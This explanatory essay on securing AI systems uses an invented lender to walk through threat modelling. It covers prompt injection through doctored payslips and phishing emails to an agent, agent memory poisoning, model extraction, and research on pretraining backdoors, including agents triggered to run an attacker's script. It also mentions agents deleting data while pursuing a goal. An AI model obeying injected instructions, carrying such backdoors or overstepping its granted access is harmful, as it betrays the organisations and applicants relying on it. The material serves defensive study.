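# Securing AI systems from inside and outside, and whether unusable security is insecure

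## The parts of an AI system and who might attack them

AI security is the practice of keeping an AI system under the control of the people responsible for it and preventing anyone else from getting what it holds. Much of it is ordinary computer security, because AI runs on servers and staff log in with passwords, so an attacker can break in without knowing any machine learning. But AI systems learn their behaviour from data, which gives attackers routes that ordinary programs don't have. An attacker can plant material in the data, or learn a good deal about a system by asking it questions. A system's threat surface is all the points at which an attacker could influence it or take something from it. In an AI system, those points are in the data, the model, and the interface through which people and other programs use the system.

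A hypothetical lender makes personal loans. It has one AI model that scores applications, and it rents a language model (an AI model that produces text) to read the payslips and bank statements applicants upload. A loan officer sees the score and a short summary of the documents before deciding.

### From training to an answer

The scoring model is trained on old loan records, each labeled as repaid or defaulted. A training program goes through the records and repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, to bring the model's predictions closer to the labels. When training ends, the weights are more or less the model, so anyone who has them can run it.

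The language model has a longer history, none of which the lender saw. The supplier first trained it on a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The supplier then trained it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answer was better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

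A loan applicant fills in a web form and uploads a payslip. The lender's software then assembles a prompt, the text the language model will work from. It contains standing instructions ("find the monthly income"), the text of the payslip, and perhaps a page of lending policy that the software has looked up in a database. The language model continues that text with an answer. The software takes the income figure from the answer, combines it with the applicant's form entries, and runs the scoring model. The score appears on the loan officer's screen.

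The data consists of the old loan records and the supplier's training text, along with the payslip and the policy page, which the system reads while running. The model consists of both sets of weights and the code that runs them. The interface includes the web form, the officer's screen, and any connection that lets another program send requests or lets the model's output trigger an action. These parts overlap. For example, the payslip enters through the interface and then becomes data, and many attacks exploit this overlap.

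### What an attacker can break

Computer security has long sorted damage under confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that information stays with the people entitled to it. Language models sometimes breach it by memorising their training text. When someone types the opening of a passage, the model may complete it with a real person's email address or phone number. Integrity means that the system does what its owners intend. Researchers have broken the integrity of an image classifier by altering pictures of stop signs so that it labelled them as speed limit signs. Availability means that the system works when its legitimate users need it. An attacker can reduce it by hiding a short instruction in a web page that tells a chatbot to carry out a long, pointless task before it answers.

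Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where most security people would write "confidentiality", because their field uses "privacy" for both leaks of training data and theft of secret information about the model itself. For systems that generate content, they add misuse, in which an attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce. Misuse is a much bigger concern for the supplier of the lender's language model than for the lender.

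### Outsiders and insiders

The National Academies' *Security and Usability*, a 2003 chapter on login systems, holds that a system is secure or insecure only relative to a threat, meaning an adversary with both the motive and the ability to attack. The adversaries it describes differ in their goals and methods. Many hackers pick whatever target is easy and don't much mind being noticed. Criminals want money and prefer to stay unseen. Industrial spies choose a target for what it holds, and may bribe its staff or take a job there.

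The distinction that matters most in practice is between outsiders, who have no granted access, and insiders. A spy who takes the job becomes an insider. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US cyber security agency CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorized access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. At the invented lender, that includes the loan officers, the engineer who prepares the training records, the engineer who left last year, and arguably the staff of the language model's supplier.

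Insiders can be a threat without meaning any harm. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* includes complacent and unintentional acts, and the National Academies committee separated malicious insiders from well-meaning ones who cause damage through curiosity or error. A defence that works against outsiders can fail against insiders. For example, the committee noted that a printed list of one-time passwords may protect well against a hacker on the network but not against a colleague who can see the list taped to a monitor.

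Suppose the lender now lets its language model email applicants about missing documents and update their loan files. That makes it an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to take actions, and it needs its own credentials to do so. CISA defines insiders as people, so calling the agent an insider extends the definition. SailPoint's security chief does this in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, and the outlet notes that he goes further than CISA's own guide. He has a commercial interest in the extension because SailPoint sells identity software, but the extension is sound. Insiders are defined by their access, unintended harm already counts, and an agent with valid credentials passes every check that keeps strangers out.

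In NIST's post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data to reach its goal and end up deleting an entire dataset or codebase.

An outsider can also use the agent's access without logging in to anything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued with five partner agencies, describes an agent that monitors a mailbox, follows instructions in a phishing email and downloads malware.

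### How this differs from ordinary software

A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code and find the line that rejects applicants who have no income, but a trained model has no such line. An analyst can still make some sense of the weights in the lender's scoring model if it is a simple formula with a dozen of them, but nobody can review a large language model's weights the way a programmer reviews code. Vassilev and colleagues point out that users can often audit open-source software, but organisations that download a model and build on it may have no equivalent way to find a weakness that someone has trained into the weights. They also cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues on hidden functions that are undetectable in theory, though it was still unclear whether anyone could make these practical. So people who want to know what a model will do have to test it, and a test covers only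 the inputs that somebody thought of trying.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in the data a model is given. The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model in the same channel. The lender's standing instructions and the applicant's payslip, for example, become one run of text. If the payslip contains an instruction in white print to report a monthly income of £9,000, nothing in the model's construction marks that line as data.

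Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the CV inside the CV. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no place for that separation because it only ever predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely, and calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with powers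 that a less privileged party can talk it into using.

In practice the two positions are close, since Vassilev and colleagues also tell designers that they may need to plan for injections getting through. David C has the better case on the analogy itself, because a developer who believes the analogy will look for an equivalent of the database fix, and there isn't one inside the model.

Permissions are also harder to set for AI agents. An administrator can usually list what an ordinary program needs to access and grant only that, a rule called least privilege. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask readers, as an open question, how to apply the rule to an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed.

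### The NIST taxonomy and the limits of defences

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented payslip with the white print.

| Dimension | Main categories | The doctored payslip |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive (scores, classifies); generative (produces text, images) | Generative |
| Stage of life | Training; deployment | Deployment |
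| Attacker's goal | Availability; integrity; privacy; for generative systems also misuse | Integrity |
| Access | Control of training data, of the model, of source code, or of material the system reads while running; ability to send queries | Control of material the system reads |
| Knowledge | Full (white-box); partial (gray-box); little or none (black-box) | Little or none |

Filling in a row like this shows which defences won't help. Neither cleaning the training data nor restricting access to the weights will do anything about the payslip. The knowledge dimension includes white-box attacks, which assume the attacker knows everything about the target. Few real attackers do, and researchers study these attacks mainly to find out how a defence holds up in the worst case.

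The paper is pessimistic about defences in general. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine learning methods in wide use, so people adopt defences because they seem to work, and new attacks may defeat them. Many defences look very strong when first published, then quickly fail against attacks their inventors hadn't foreseen. Testing a defence properly means trying hard to break it, which is slow. There are also few reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers often can't be compared. Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy.

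Some of the limits are mathematical. The paper cites one result that no model-based detector can block every impermissible output, and another that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, a prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Neither result shows how to find the prompt, so the paper still recommends adversarial testing before release, which can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than most people would bother with. But it does not regard such testing as enough where the stakes are high.

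The taxonomy covers deliberate attacks but leaves out failures with no attacker, such as an agent wiping a dataset while trying to be helpful. This gap matters for anyone running agents. Even on deliberate attacks, the March 2025 edition has only two paragraphs on agent security.

### Measuring a defence that sometimes fails

Defences sometimes fail, so anyone relying on one needs to know how often. Suppose the invented lender filters uploaded documents before the language model reads them. In one month applicants upload 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain hidden instructions. The filter stops 16 of those 20, but also 49 of the 980 harmless documents. Of the 4 bad documents that get through, 3 change the income figure.

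- The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that a check lets through: 4 out of 20, or 20%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted: 3 out of 20, or 15%.

Because harmless documents outnumber attacks by 49 to 1 here, a 5% false alarm rate means that 49 of the 65 documents the filter stops are harmless, or about three in four. The 15% success rate applies to a single document. An attacker who can submit ten, each with an independent 15% chance of working, has about an 80% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.85¹⁰). For the same reason, it helps to check what a published attack success rate counts. Some evaluators count single attempts and others count test scenarios, and an evaluator who allows ten tries per scenario will report a far higher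 figure for the same system.

Someone at the lender has to look at those 65 documents, so the filter's usefulness now depends partly on that person. Usability means whether the intended users can do a task correctly and how much effort it takes. The lender could measure it by giving a group of loan officers a stack of stopped documents and recording how many each officer sorts correctly and how long it takes. Whether officers like the screen is a separate matter, because they might find it quick and pleasant and still release the doctored payslip.

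The National Academies committee thought that login and privacy schemes will fail if their designers ignore what people can and can't do. People cannot remember all their passwords, so they write them down and put the note under the keyboard. Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST similarly expect consumers to keep giving agents their own passwords unless the secure way of granting access is also the easy way. People who claim that unusable security is insecure have this sort of behaviour in mind.

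## Listing the attacks and deciding which to deal with first

An organisation can't defend every part of a system at once, so it has to list the possible attacks and decide which to deal with first. The result is a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can reach, what they want and what the defender could lose.

### Drawing the system

Listing the attacks starts with drawing a data flow diagram, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) sets out the usual conventions. Rectangles are people or outside systems, circles are processes, and arrows show data moving between them. A dashed line across an arrow marks a privilege boundary, beyond which people and programs have more rights to change things.

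On the invented lender's diagram, most of the arrows follow an application from the web form through the two models to the officer's screen, and another comes from the policy database. Two more are easy to forget because they aren't used on an ordinary day. One carries old loan records into the training program, and the other carries new versions of the language model from the supplier.

The next step is to mark every point where outside material enters the system. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, advises treating web pages, emails and uploaded documents as hostile. It also treats the language model's output as untrusted, so the arrow leaving the model needs a mark too.

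*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 systems for controlling what agents may do, treats instructions and data as a single flow because a language model takes them in together. So anyone who can put text on an arrow into the lender's language model can try to give it orders. The policy page is one possible source of such orders, even though the lender wrote it.

Each mark should have a note beside it listing who can write there. "Staff" is too vague; if forty people can edit the policy page, the note should include that number and their job titles. For agents, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) has a useful list of people to consider, including the providers and maintainers of the agent's tools and the operators of the registries from which developers download them.

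The next step is to ask what each of these people might want. An applicant wants a loan, and an engineer leaving for a competitor might want to take something with them. It's harder to think of anyone who would gain from making the lender's scores slightly worse for everybody, so defending against that attack can wait.

### The lender's table

The remaining steps are to estimate how often each attack will succeed and what it will cost, rank the results, and give each row an owner and a review date. The ranking uses one multiplication:

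expected yearly loss = expected successes per year × average loss per success

A frequency of 0.2 means once in five years. The loss should include staff time, fines and compensation as well as stolen money. Every figure below is invented and assumes the lender's existing defences are in place.

| | Part | Attack and aim | Who could do it | Times a year | Loss each time | Yearly loss | Owner, next review |
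|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data | Hide an instruction in a payslip to get a loan | Applicant (outsider) | 12 | £6,000 | £72,000 | Head of lending, March |
| 2 | Interface | Steal an officer's login and sell applicants' details | Criminal (outsider) | 0.2 | £300,000 | £60,000 | Head of IT, March |
| 3 | Interface | Email the agent an instruction to send out someone's loan file | Anyone with the address (outsider, using the agent's access) | 0.5 | £90,000 | £45,000 | Head of IT, January |
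| 4 | Model | Use an old account to take the scoring weights to a competitor | Former engineer (insider) | 0.05 | £600,000 | £30,000 | Head of IT, March |
| 5 | Interface | Release stopped documents for a bribe | Loan officer (insider) | 0.3 | £80,000 | £24,000 | Fraud manager, March |
| 6 | Model | Send fake applications and use the decisions to copy the scoring model | Fraud ring (outsider) | 0.5 | £40,000 | £20,000 | Head of risk, June |
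| 7 | Model | Plant hidden behaviour in the rented language model | Employee of the supplier (insider) | 0.01 | £1,500,000 | £15,000 | Purchasing manager, March |
| 8 | Data | Loosen the policy page to meet a sales target | Employee with edit rights (insider) | 0.2 | £50,000 | £10,000 | Compliance manager, June |
| 9 | Data | Relabel old defaults as repaid so that friends score well | Engineer preparing the records (insider) | 0.02 | £400,000 | £8,000 | Head of risk, June |
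| 10 | Interface | Upload enormous documents to run up the language model bill | Anyone (outsider) | 1 | £5,000 | £5,000 | Head of IT, June |

The payslip figure is based on the three documents a month, or 36 a year, that get through the lender's filter and change the income figure. If loan officers notice two-thirds of those, 12 bad loans a year remain. The supplier figure in row 7 is a guess, because the lender has never experienced an attack like that.

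A row's owner needs enough authority to make changes and shouldn't be the person the row is about, so the engineer who prepares the training records doesn't own row 9. The agent's row has the earliest review date because the agent is new.

### When one guess is wrong

If the guess about the supplier is ten times too low, the true figure is 0.1 a year instead of 0.01. The expected loss then rises from £15,000 to £150,000, more than double the payslip loss, and the row moves from seventh place to first. If the guess is ten times too high, the expected loss is £1,500 and the row comes last. The row could therefore belong anywhere in the table, but a reader who sees only "£15,000" can't tell that.

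The lender doesn't need an exact probability, though. The supplier row overtakes the payslips row when its yearly probability passes 0.048 (£72,000 ÷ £1,500,000), or about once in 21 years. Staff can therefore discuss whether a tampered model is likelier than that, which is much easier to settle than an exact figure. They can also ask the supplier who can change the weights and who checks the changes. In the meantime, the table should show the range as well as the guess.

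Expected loss also doesn't show how much damage a single event would do. The lender can absorb twelve losses of £6,000, but one loss of £1.5 million might put it out of business. It makes sense to mark any row with a loss the organisation couldn't survive, wherever it ranks.

The attack in the top row isn't always the one to deal with first. Closing the former engineer's account might take an afternoon and remove most of a £30,000 yearly loss. A second document filter that halves the payslip loss would cost £50,000 a year and save only £36,000. The lender should close the account first, although it is in the fourth row, and look for a cheaper way to reduce the payslip loss.

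### What the public catalogues offer

A team working from memory will miss attacks, so public catalogues help. The best known for AI is ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting access to a model. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a training company, counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. It suggests that teams go through the tactics one at a time and ask what an attacker could do with the access their system allows.

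One of the case studies is relevant to row 6. In 2020 Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to test them) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, then looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly. Those inputs made the real model approve requests it should have denied. A fraud ring with a copy of the lender's scoring model could search for approvable applications in the same way, so £40,000 may be too low.

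ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now issues a release every month and lets users filter techniques by maturity. The filter helps with the likelihood column, because a technique marked only as "feasible" has worked for researchers and may deserve a lower figure than one that criminals already use.

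The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) objected that ATLAS had gaps on systems of agents and relied on attacks already documented. MITRE has since added many techniques for agents. The second objection still holds, because ATLAS is based on evidence. The 57 case studies also don't show how often attacks happen, since some of them, like Microsoft's, are exercises.

ATLAS can also show where several attacks depend on the same step. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by mapping attacks on it to ATLAS and identifying the techniques that attackers used repeatedly. In the lender's table, the payslip, the email to the agent and the loosened policy page all work by getting text into the language model. Limiting what the model's output can change would reduce the risk from all three.

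OWASP (2026), a community project best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a top ten for applications that use language models. The current edition, from August 2026, puts prompt injection first, leaks of sensitive information second and "excessive agency" third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. OWASP (2025) has a separate top ten for agents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the first list is for a model that is a component of an application, and the second is for one that acts. The lender needed only the first list until it let its language model send emails, and now it needs both.

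For the 2026 language-model list, OWASP checked its experts' votes against real incidents for the first time. It gathered 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the votes three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against it, so fewer clean attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the counts would look the same if victims hadn't noticed the attacks or if attackers seldom tried. The lender should trust its own filter's records over either the votes or the incident counts.

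Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and it ended up seventh. It covers false or misleading output that people or programs rely on, and it needs no attacker. For example, the lender's language model could misread an honest payslip, and the loan officer could believe it. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) similarly concludes that researchers concentrate on novel attacks while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice. The lender's table has no row for honest mistakes. It's reasonable to keep them out of a list of attackers, but they need their own list, and they may cost the lender more than attacks do.

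Threat intelligence is shared information about current attackers and their methods. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the sources for AI and rates ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature. The AI Incident Database is a public record of harms, so it can also help with estimating likelihoods. Other sources contain little. The AI Vulnerability Database, for example, showed 40 vulnerabilities, all with 2022 or 2023 numbers. Some security companies publish digital fingerprints of malicious model files so that others can check what they download. These fingerprints don't help the lender check its language model, because it rents the model and never receives the file.

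*STRIDE-AI* (2026) points out that ATLAS has no procedure for assessing a system and that the OWASP language-model list has no method covering a system's whole life. Public catalogues also don't include local facts, so someone has to investigate the lender to find out that a former engineer's account still works or that forty people can edit its policy page.

### How threat models go wrong

The most common shortcut is to copy a catalogue and call it a threat model. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends ATLAS partly because teams without a shared vocabulary tend to reduce security to a checkbox exercise, but a team can treat ATLAS as a checklist just as easily. A reviewer can check whether a given row matches an arrow on the diagram and whether a given arrow has rows in the list. A copied list soon fails this check because it includes rows for parts the system doesn't contain.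 It often also keeps the catalogue's order, which may not suit the system. OWASP, for example, ranks runaway consumption sixth, while the lender's list puts the equivalent attack last.

A threat model can leave out suppliers and staff if it assumes that data moving within a trust boundary is secure. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) makes this assumption in a healthcare example with eight trust boundaries. It treats data that crosses a boundary as a possible route for attack, and data that stays within one as secure "due to mutual trust". This keeps the analysis manageable. But if the lender drew one boundary around its own offices and made the same assumption, its table would omit the bribed officer, the loosened policy page and the relabelled records. A reviewer can catch such omissions by comparing the threat model with the organisation's lists of active accounts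 and paid suppliers. If anyone with access is missing from the table, the omission needs an explanation.

Another fault is to assume that the user is always paying attention. The payslip row depends on officers noticing two-thirds of the altered figures. If they notice only one-third, 24 bad loans get through and the yearly loss doubles to £144,000. If "the loan officer checks the summary" is counted as a complete defence, the loss becomes zero and the biggest row in the table disappears. *Secure human oversight of AI* avoids this by treating the people who oversee a system as part of what an attacker might target. OWASP's agent list also has an entry for attacks that exploit people's trust in agents. For every row where the defence is a person, a reviewer should ask for that person's measured miss rate. If nobody has measured it, the row needs a range, as the supplier row does.

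Finally, a threat model can go out of date within a few months. The lender's third row didn't exist until the lender gave its language model an email account. This can happen even when the lender has changed nothing. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to systems that connect models to outside tools, includes the "rug pull", in which a tool's behaviour changes after users have come to rely on it. The rug pull partly fits several categories on OWASP's agent list but matches none exactly, so a team that works only from that list could miss it. A reviewer can check for outdated threat models by comparing the date of the last revision with the records of new models, tools, permissions and suppliers' updates. If the agent gained the power to edit loan files in May and the threat model was last revised in February, the threat model describes the system as it was before that change.

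## Protecting the data a system learns from and looks up

Data poisoning means planting material in the data a system learns from, so that the system learns something the attacker wants. An attacker could use it to make a model worse at everything, but the owner would probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the behaviour it adds appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Researchers also use "poisoning" for planting false material in the documents and notes a system looks up while answering, which misleads the system without changing its weights.

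### Who can write to the data

Much of the text for pretraining, a language model's first round of training, comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can contribute to it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset.

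Fewer people can write to the data for fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. They include the developer's staff and the contractors who write example answers or judge the model's. Souly and colleagues think an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, though researchers have studied this less than poisoning the web. If a product is trained on its users' thumbs-up ratings, every user can write to its training data too.

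At the invented lender, the engineer who prepares the repayment records and the staff who record payments can change the labels. Borrowers also have some influence, because they decide whether to repay.

Anyone who can edit a document can poison a system that looks it up. Forty employees can edit the lender's policy page, and anyone can publish a page that a system searching the web might retrieve.

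### Notes that an agent keeps

Some AI agents also keep a long-term memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memories, describes agents that, at the end of a session, save some of what happened and, before the next session, retrieve whatever seems relevant to the new request. The attacker changes only something the agent reads in one session, not the later requests.

According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), these attacks work because agents retrieve old entries without checking where they came from. In the paper's tests, the attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average across two agents. Existing defences against prompt injection didn't solve the problem, partly because a poisoned memory can take weeks to have any effect.

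*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack into three steps: the agent has to save the attacker's material, retrieve it for a later request and act on it. Many agents summarise what they save, so the saved entry needn't repeat the attacker's words, and searching the memory for suspicious phrases can miss it.

Suppose the lender's agent keeps notes on employers. An applicant uploads a letter, apparently from a payroll office, saying that the firm's payslips never show a tax code. The letter contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them doesn't catch it, and the agent saves the claim as a fact. A month later, someone else uploads a forged payslip with no tax code, and the agent treats the missing code as normal.

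*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) identifies a related gap in A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for anomalous memories by comparing reasoning paths, which plain facts don't have. The lender would do better to keep notes from an applicant's documents in that applicant's file. A member of staff should have to approve any note that affects other applicants, and the note should carry its source and date.

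### The 250-document study

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their text is far more than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of planted documents mattered more than the percentage.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They trained each combination with three different random seeds, making 72 models in all.

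The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, yet the same 250 poisoned documents were enough. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

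The result also held in some smaller experiments. When the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

But gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence about planting something simple in a raw model, but we can't infer from it how many documents a more damaging attack would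 need.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more damaging behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

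They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. That could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the poisoning.

At the 0.1% rate, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% of prompts with the rare one. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The success rate on a single try could be much lower. If every try had the same independent chance of success, about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure, and about 0.35% would produce the 10.5%.

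The attack was stronger in larger models. With the ordinary trigger, it succeeded 13.1% of the time against the smallest agent and 51.9% against the middle one. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has tested this. They also planted only one fixed command, so their results don't show whether a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings would persist equally well.

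Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

### Document counts and percentages

The two studies describe the amount of poison differently, but it's easy to convert between them:

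share of training text = documents × average tokens per document ÷ total tokens

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Planted documents | Planted tokens | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
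| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | Command for 92.7% of prompts (ordinary trigger) or 10.5% (rare trigger) |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Command for 1.4% of prompts (rare trigger, one run) |

All the agent models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens. That experiment can't show whether the share or the amount of poisoned text mattered. Souly and colleagues could separate the two because they kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text.

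An attacker targeting a developer with, say, 10 trillion tokens of training text would have to plant 10 billion tokens if the 92.7% result depends on the share of planted text, but only 100 million if it depends on the amount.

The attack in the bottom row used about as much planted text as the 250-document attack but had a much weaker result, probably because running a command is harder to learn than producing gibberish and because the agents had a lot of clean training afterwards. The 1.4% figure is unreliable. A run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise, since they did only one run at each poisoning rate.

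### Controlling sources, copies and approvals

The earliest defence is to control where the data comes from. A developer can favour trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. This hinders an outsider who publishes a few new web pages, but it doesn't help against an attacker who edits a trusted site or is an employee. This defence also depends on data provenance, a record of where each item came from and who changed it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security for language models, still lists checking provenance at scale as a problem for future research.

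The lender has a much smaller problem, since all its repayment labels should come from its own payment ledger. It can only ask the supplier of its rented language model where the training text came from. Uploaded documents come from the applicant, who wants a loan and so has a motive to alter them. With the applicant's permission, the lender could sometimes get the income figure directly from the applicant's bank instead of from a file the applicant controls.

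The next defence is to keep a fixed copy of the data and record its hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one label changes the hash, so the training program can recalculate it before every run and stop if it doesn't match the recorded one. The person who prepares the data mustn't be able to change the recorded hash.

A hash shows only that the data hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. If the engineer relabelled the defaults before then, the poisoned data will match the hash. The saved copy is still useful because the lender can examine it when investigating and retrain from an earlier one. The lender can also hash uploaded documents on arrival, so that nobody can swap a file unnoticed after the model has read it. It should hash the model's standing instructions and settings too, since *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*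 (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) notes that such files remain weakly protected even where developers routinely verify the weights.

The lender can deal with the engineer more directly by separating the right to add data from the right to approve it, so that one person prepares the labels and another approves them before the lender records the hash. This stops somebody acting alone, but not two people working together, and it does very little if the approver clicks "approve" without checking the labels.

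Whether an approver catches altered labels depends on what the approver checks. Suppose the lender has 50,000 old loans, of which 2,500 defaulted, and the engineer relabels 40 defaults at one employer as repaid. The overall default rate falls from 5% to 4.92%, a change nobody would question. If that employer's workers had 60 loans and 45 defaults, their default rate falls from 75% to about 8%. An approver who inspects 100 loans at random has only about an 8% chance of seeing any of the altered labels. A program that compares every label with the ledger would find all 40.

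The ledger comparison would miss an attack in which every label is true. A fraud ring could take out many small loans through one invented employer and repay them all, hoping that the next version of the scoring model will score applicants from that employer well enough to get larger loans. The lender could look for sudden clusters of new borrowers and limit how much any one employer can influence the score. Bad labels can also unintentionally change how the model treats different groups of applicants, and the ledger comparison would catch some of those errors too.

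### Filtering

Filters look for items that seem out of place, such as documents containing strange strings or records unlike the rest. They can catch clumsy poisoning, but an attacker who expects a filter can plant more poisoned items. If a filter misses 20% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 1,250 gets 250 through. The gibberish attack failed with 100 documents. To keep the number below that, the miss rate would have to be under 8%, or under 1% if the attacker planted 10,000.

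Some poisoned material also contains very little that a filter could detect. The more effective documents in the agent study read like normal technical writing, and the ordinary trigger was a file path.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, did the same for fine-tuning data. They used harmless-looking examples to give models a hidden liking for a target such as the United Kingdom, and the attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. Telling the filtering model exactly how the attack worked did not reliably stop it, nor did having a different model paraphrase every answer in the dataset.

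This setting favoured the attacker, because the datasets in the main experiments were entirely poisoned. The simpler defences also stopped some standard attacks, so filtering is still worth doing, but it can't show that a dataset is clean.

Draganov and colleagues also found that the strength of their attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike in the 250-document study. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 was as potent as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding trusted data might therefore weaken this kind of poisoning but do little about a backdoor that needs a fixed number of examples, so a defender who doesn't know which attack they face shouldn't rely on it.

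The lender can filter uploaded documents for hidden text or obvious edits, but the filter won't catch the payroll letter, which makes a false claim in ordinary English.

### Testing the finished model

Examining the trained model is the last chance to find poisoning before release. Benchmark scores aren't enough to detect it, as the agent study showed, so researchers have built tests specifically for poisoning. Those tests had mixed results in 2026.

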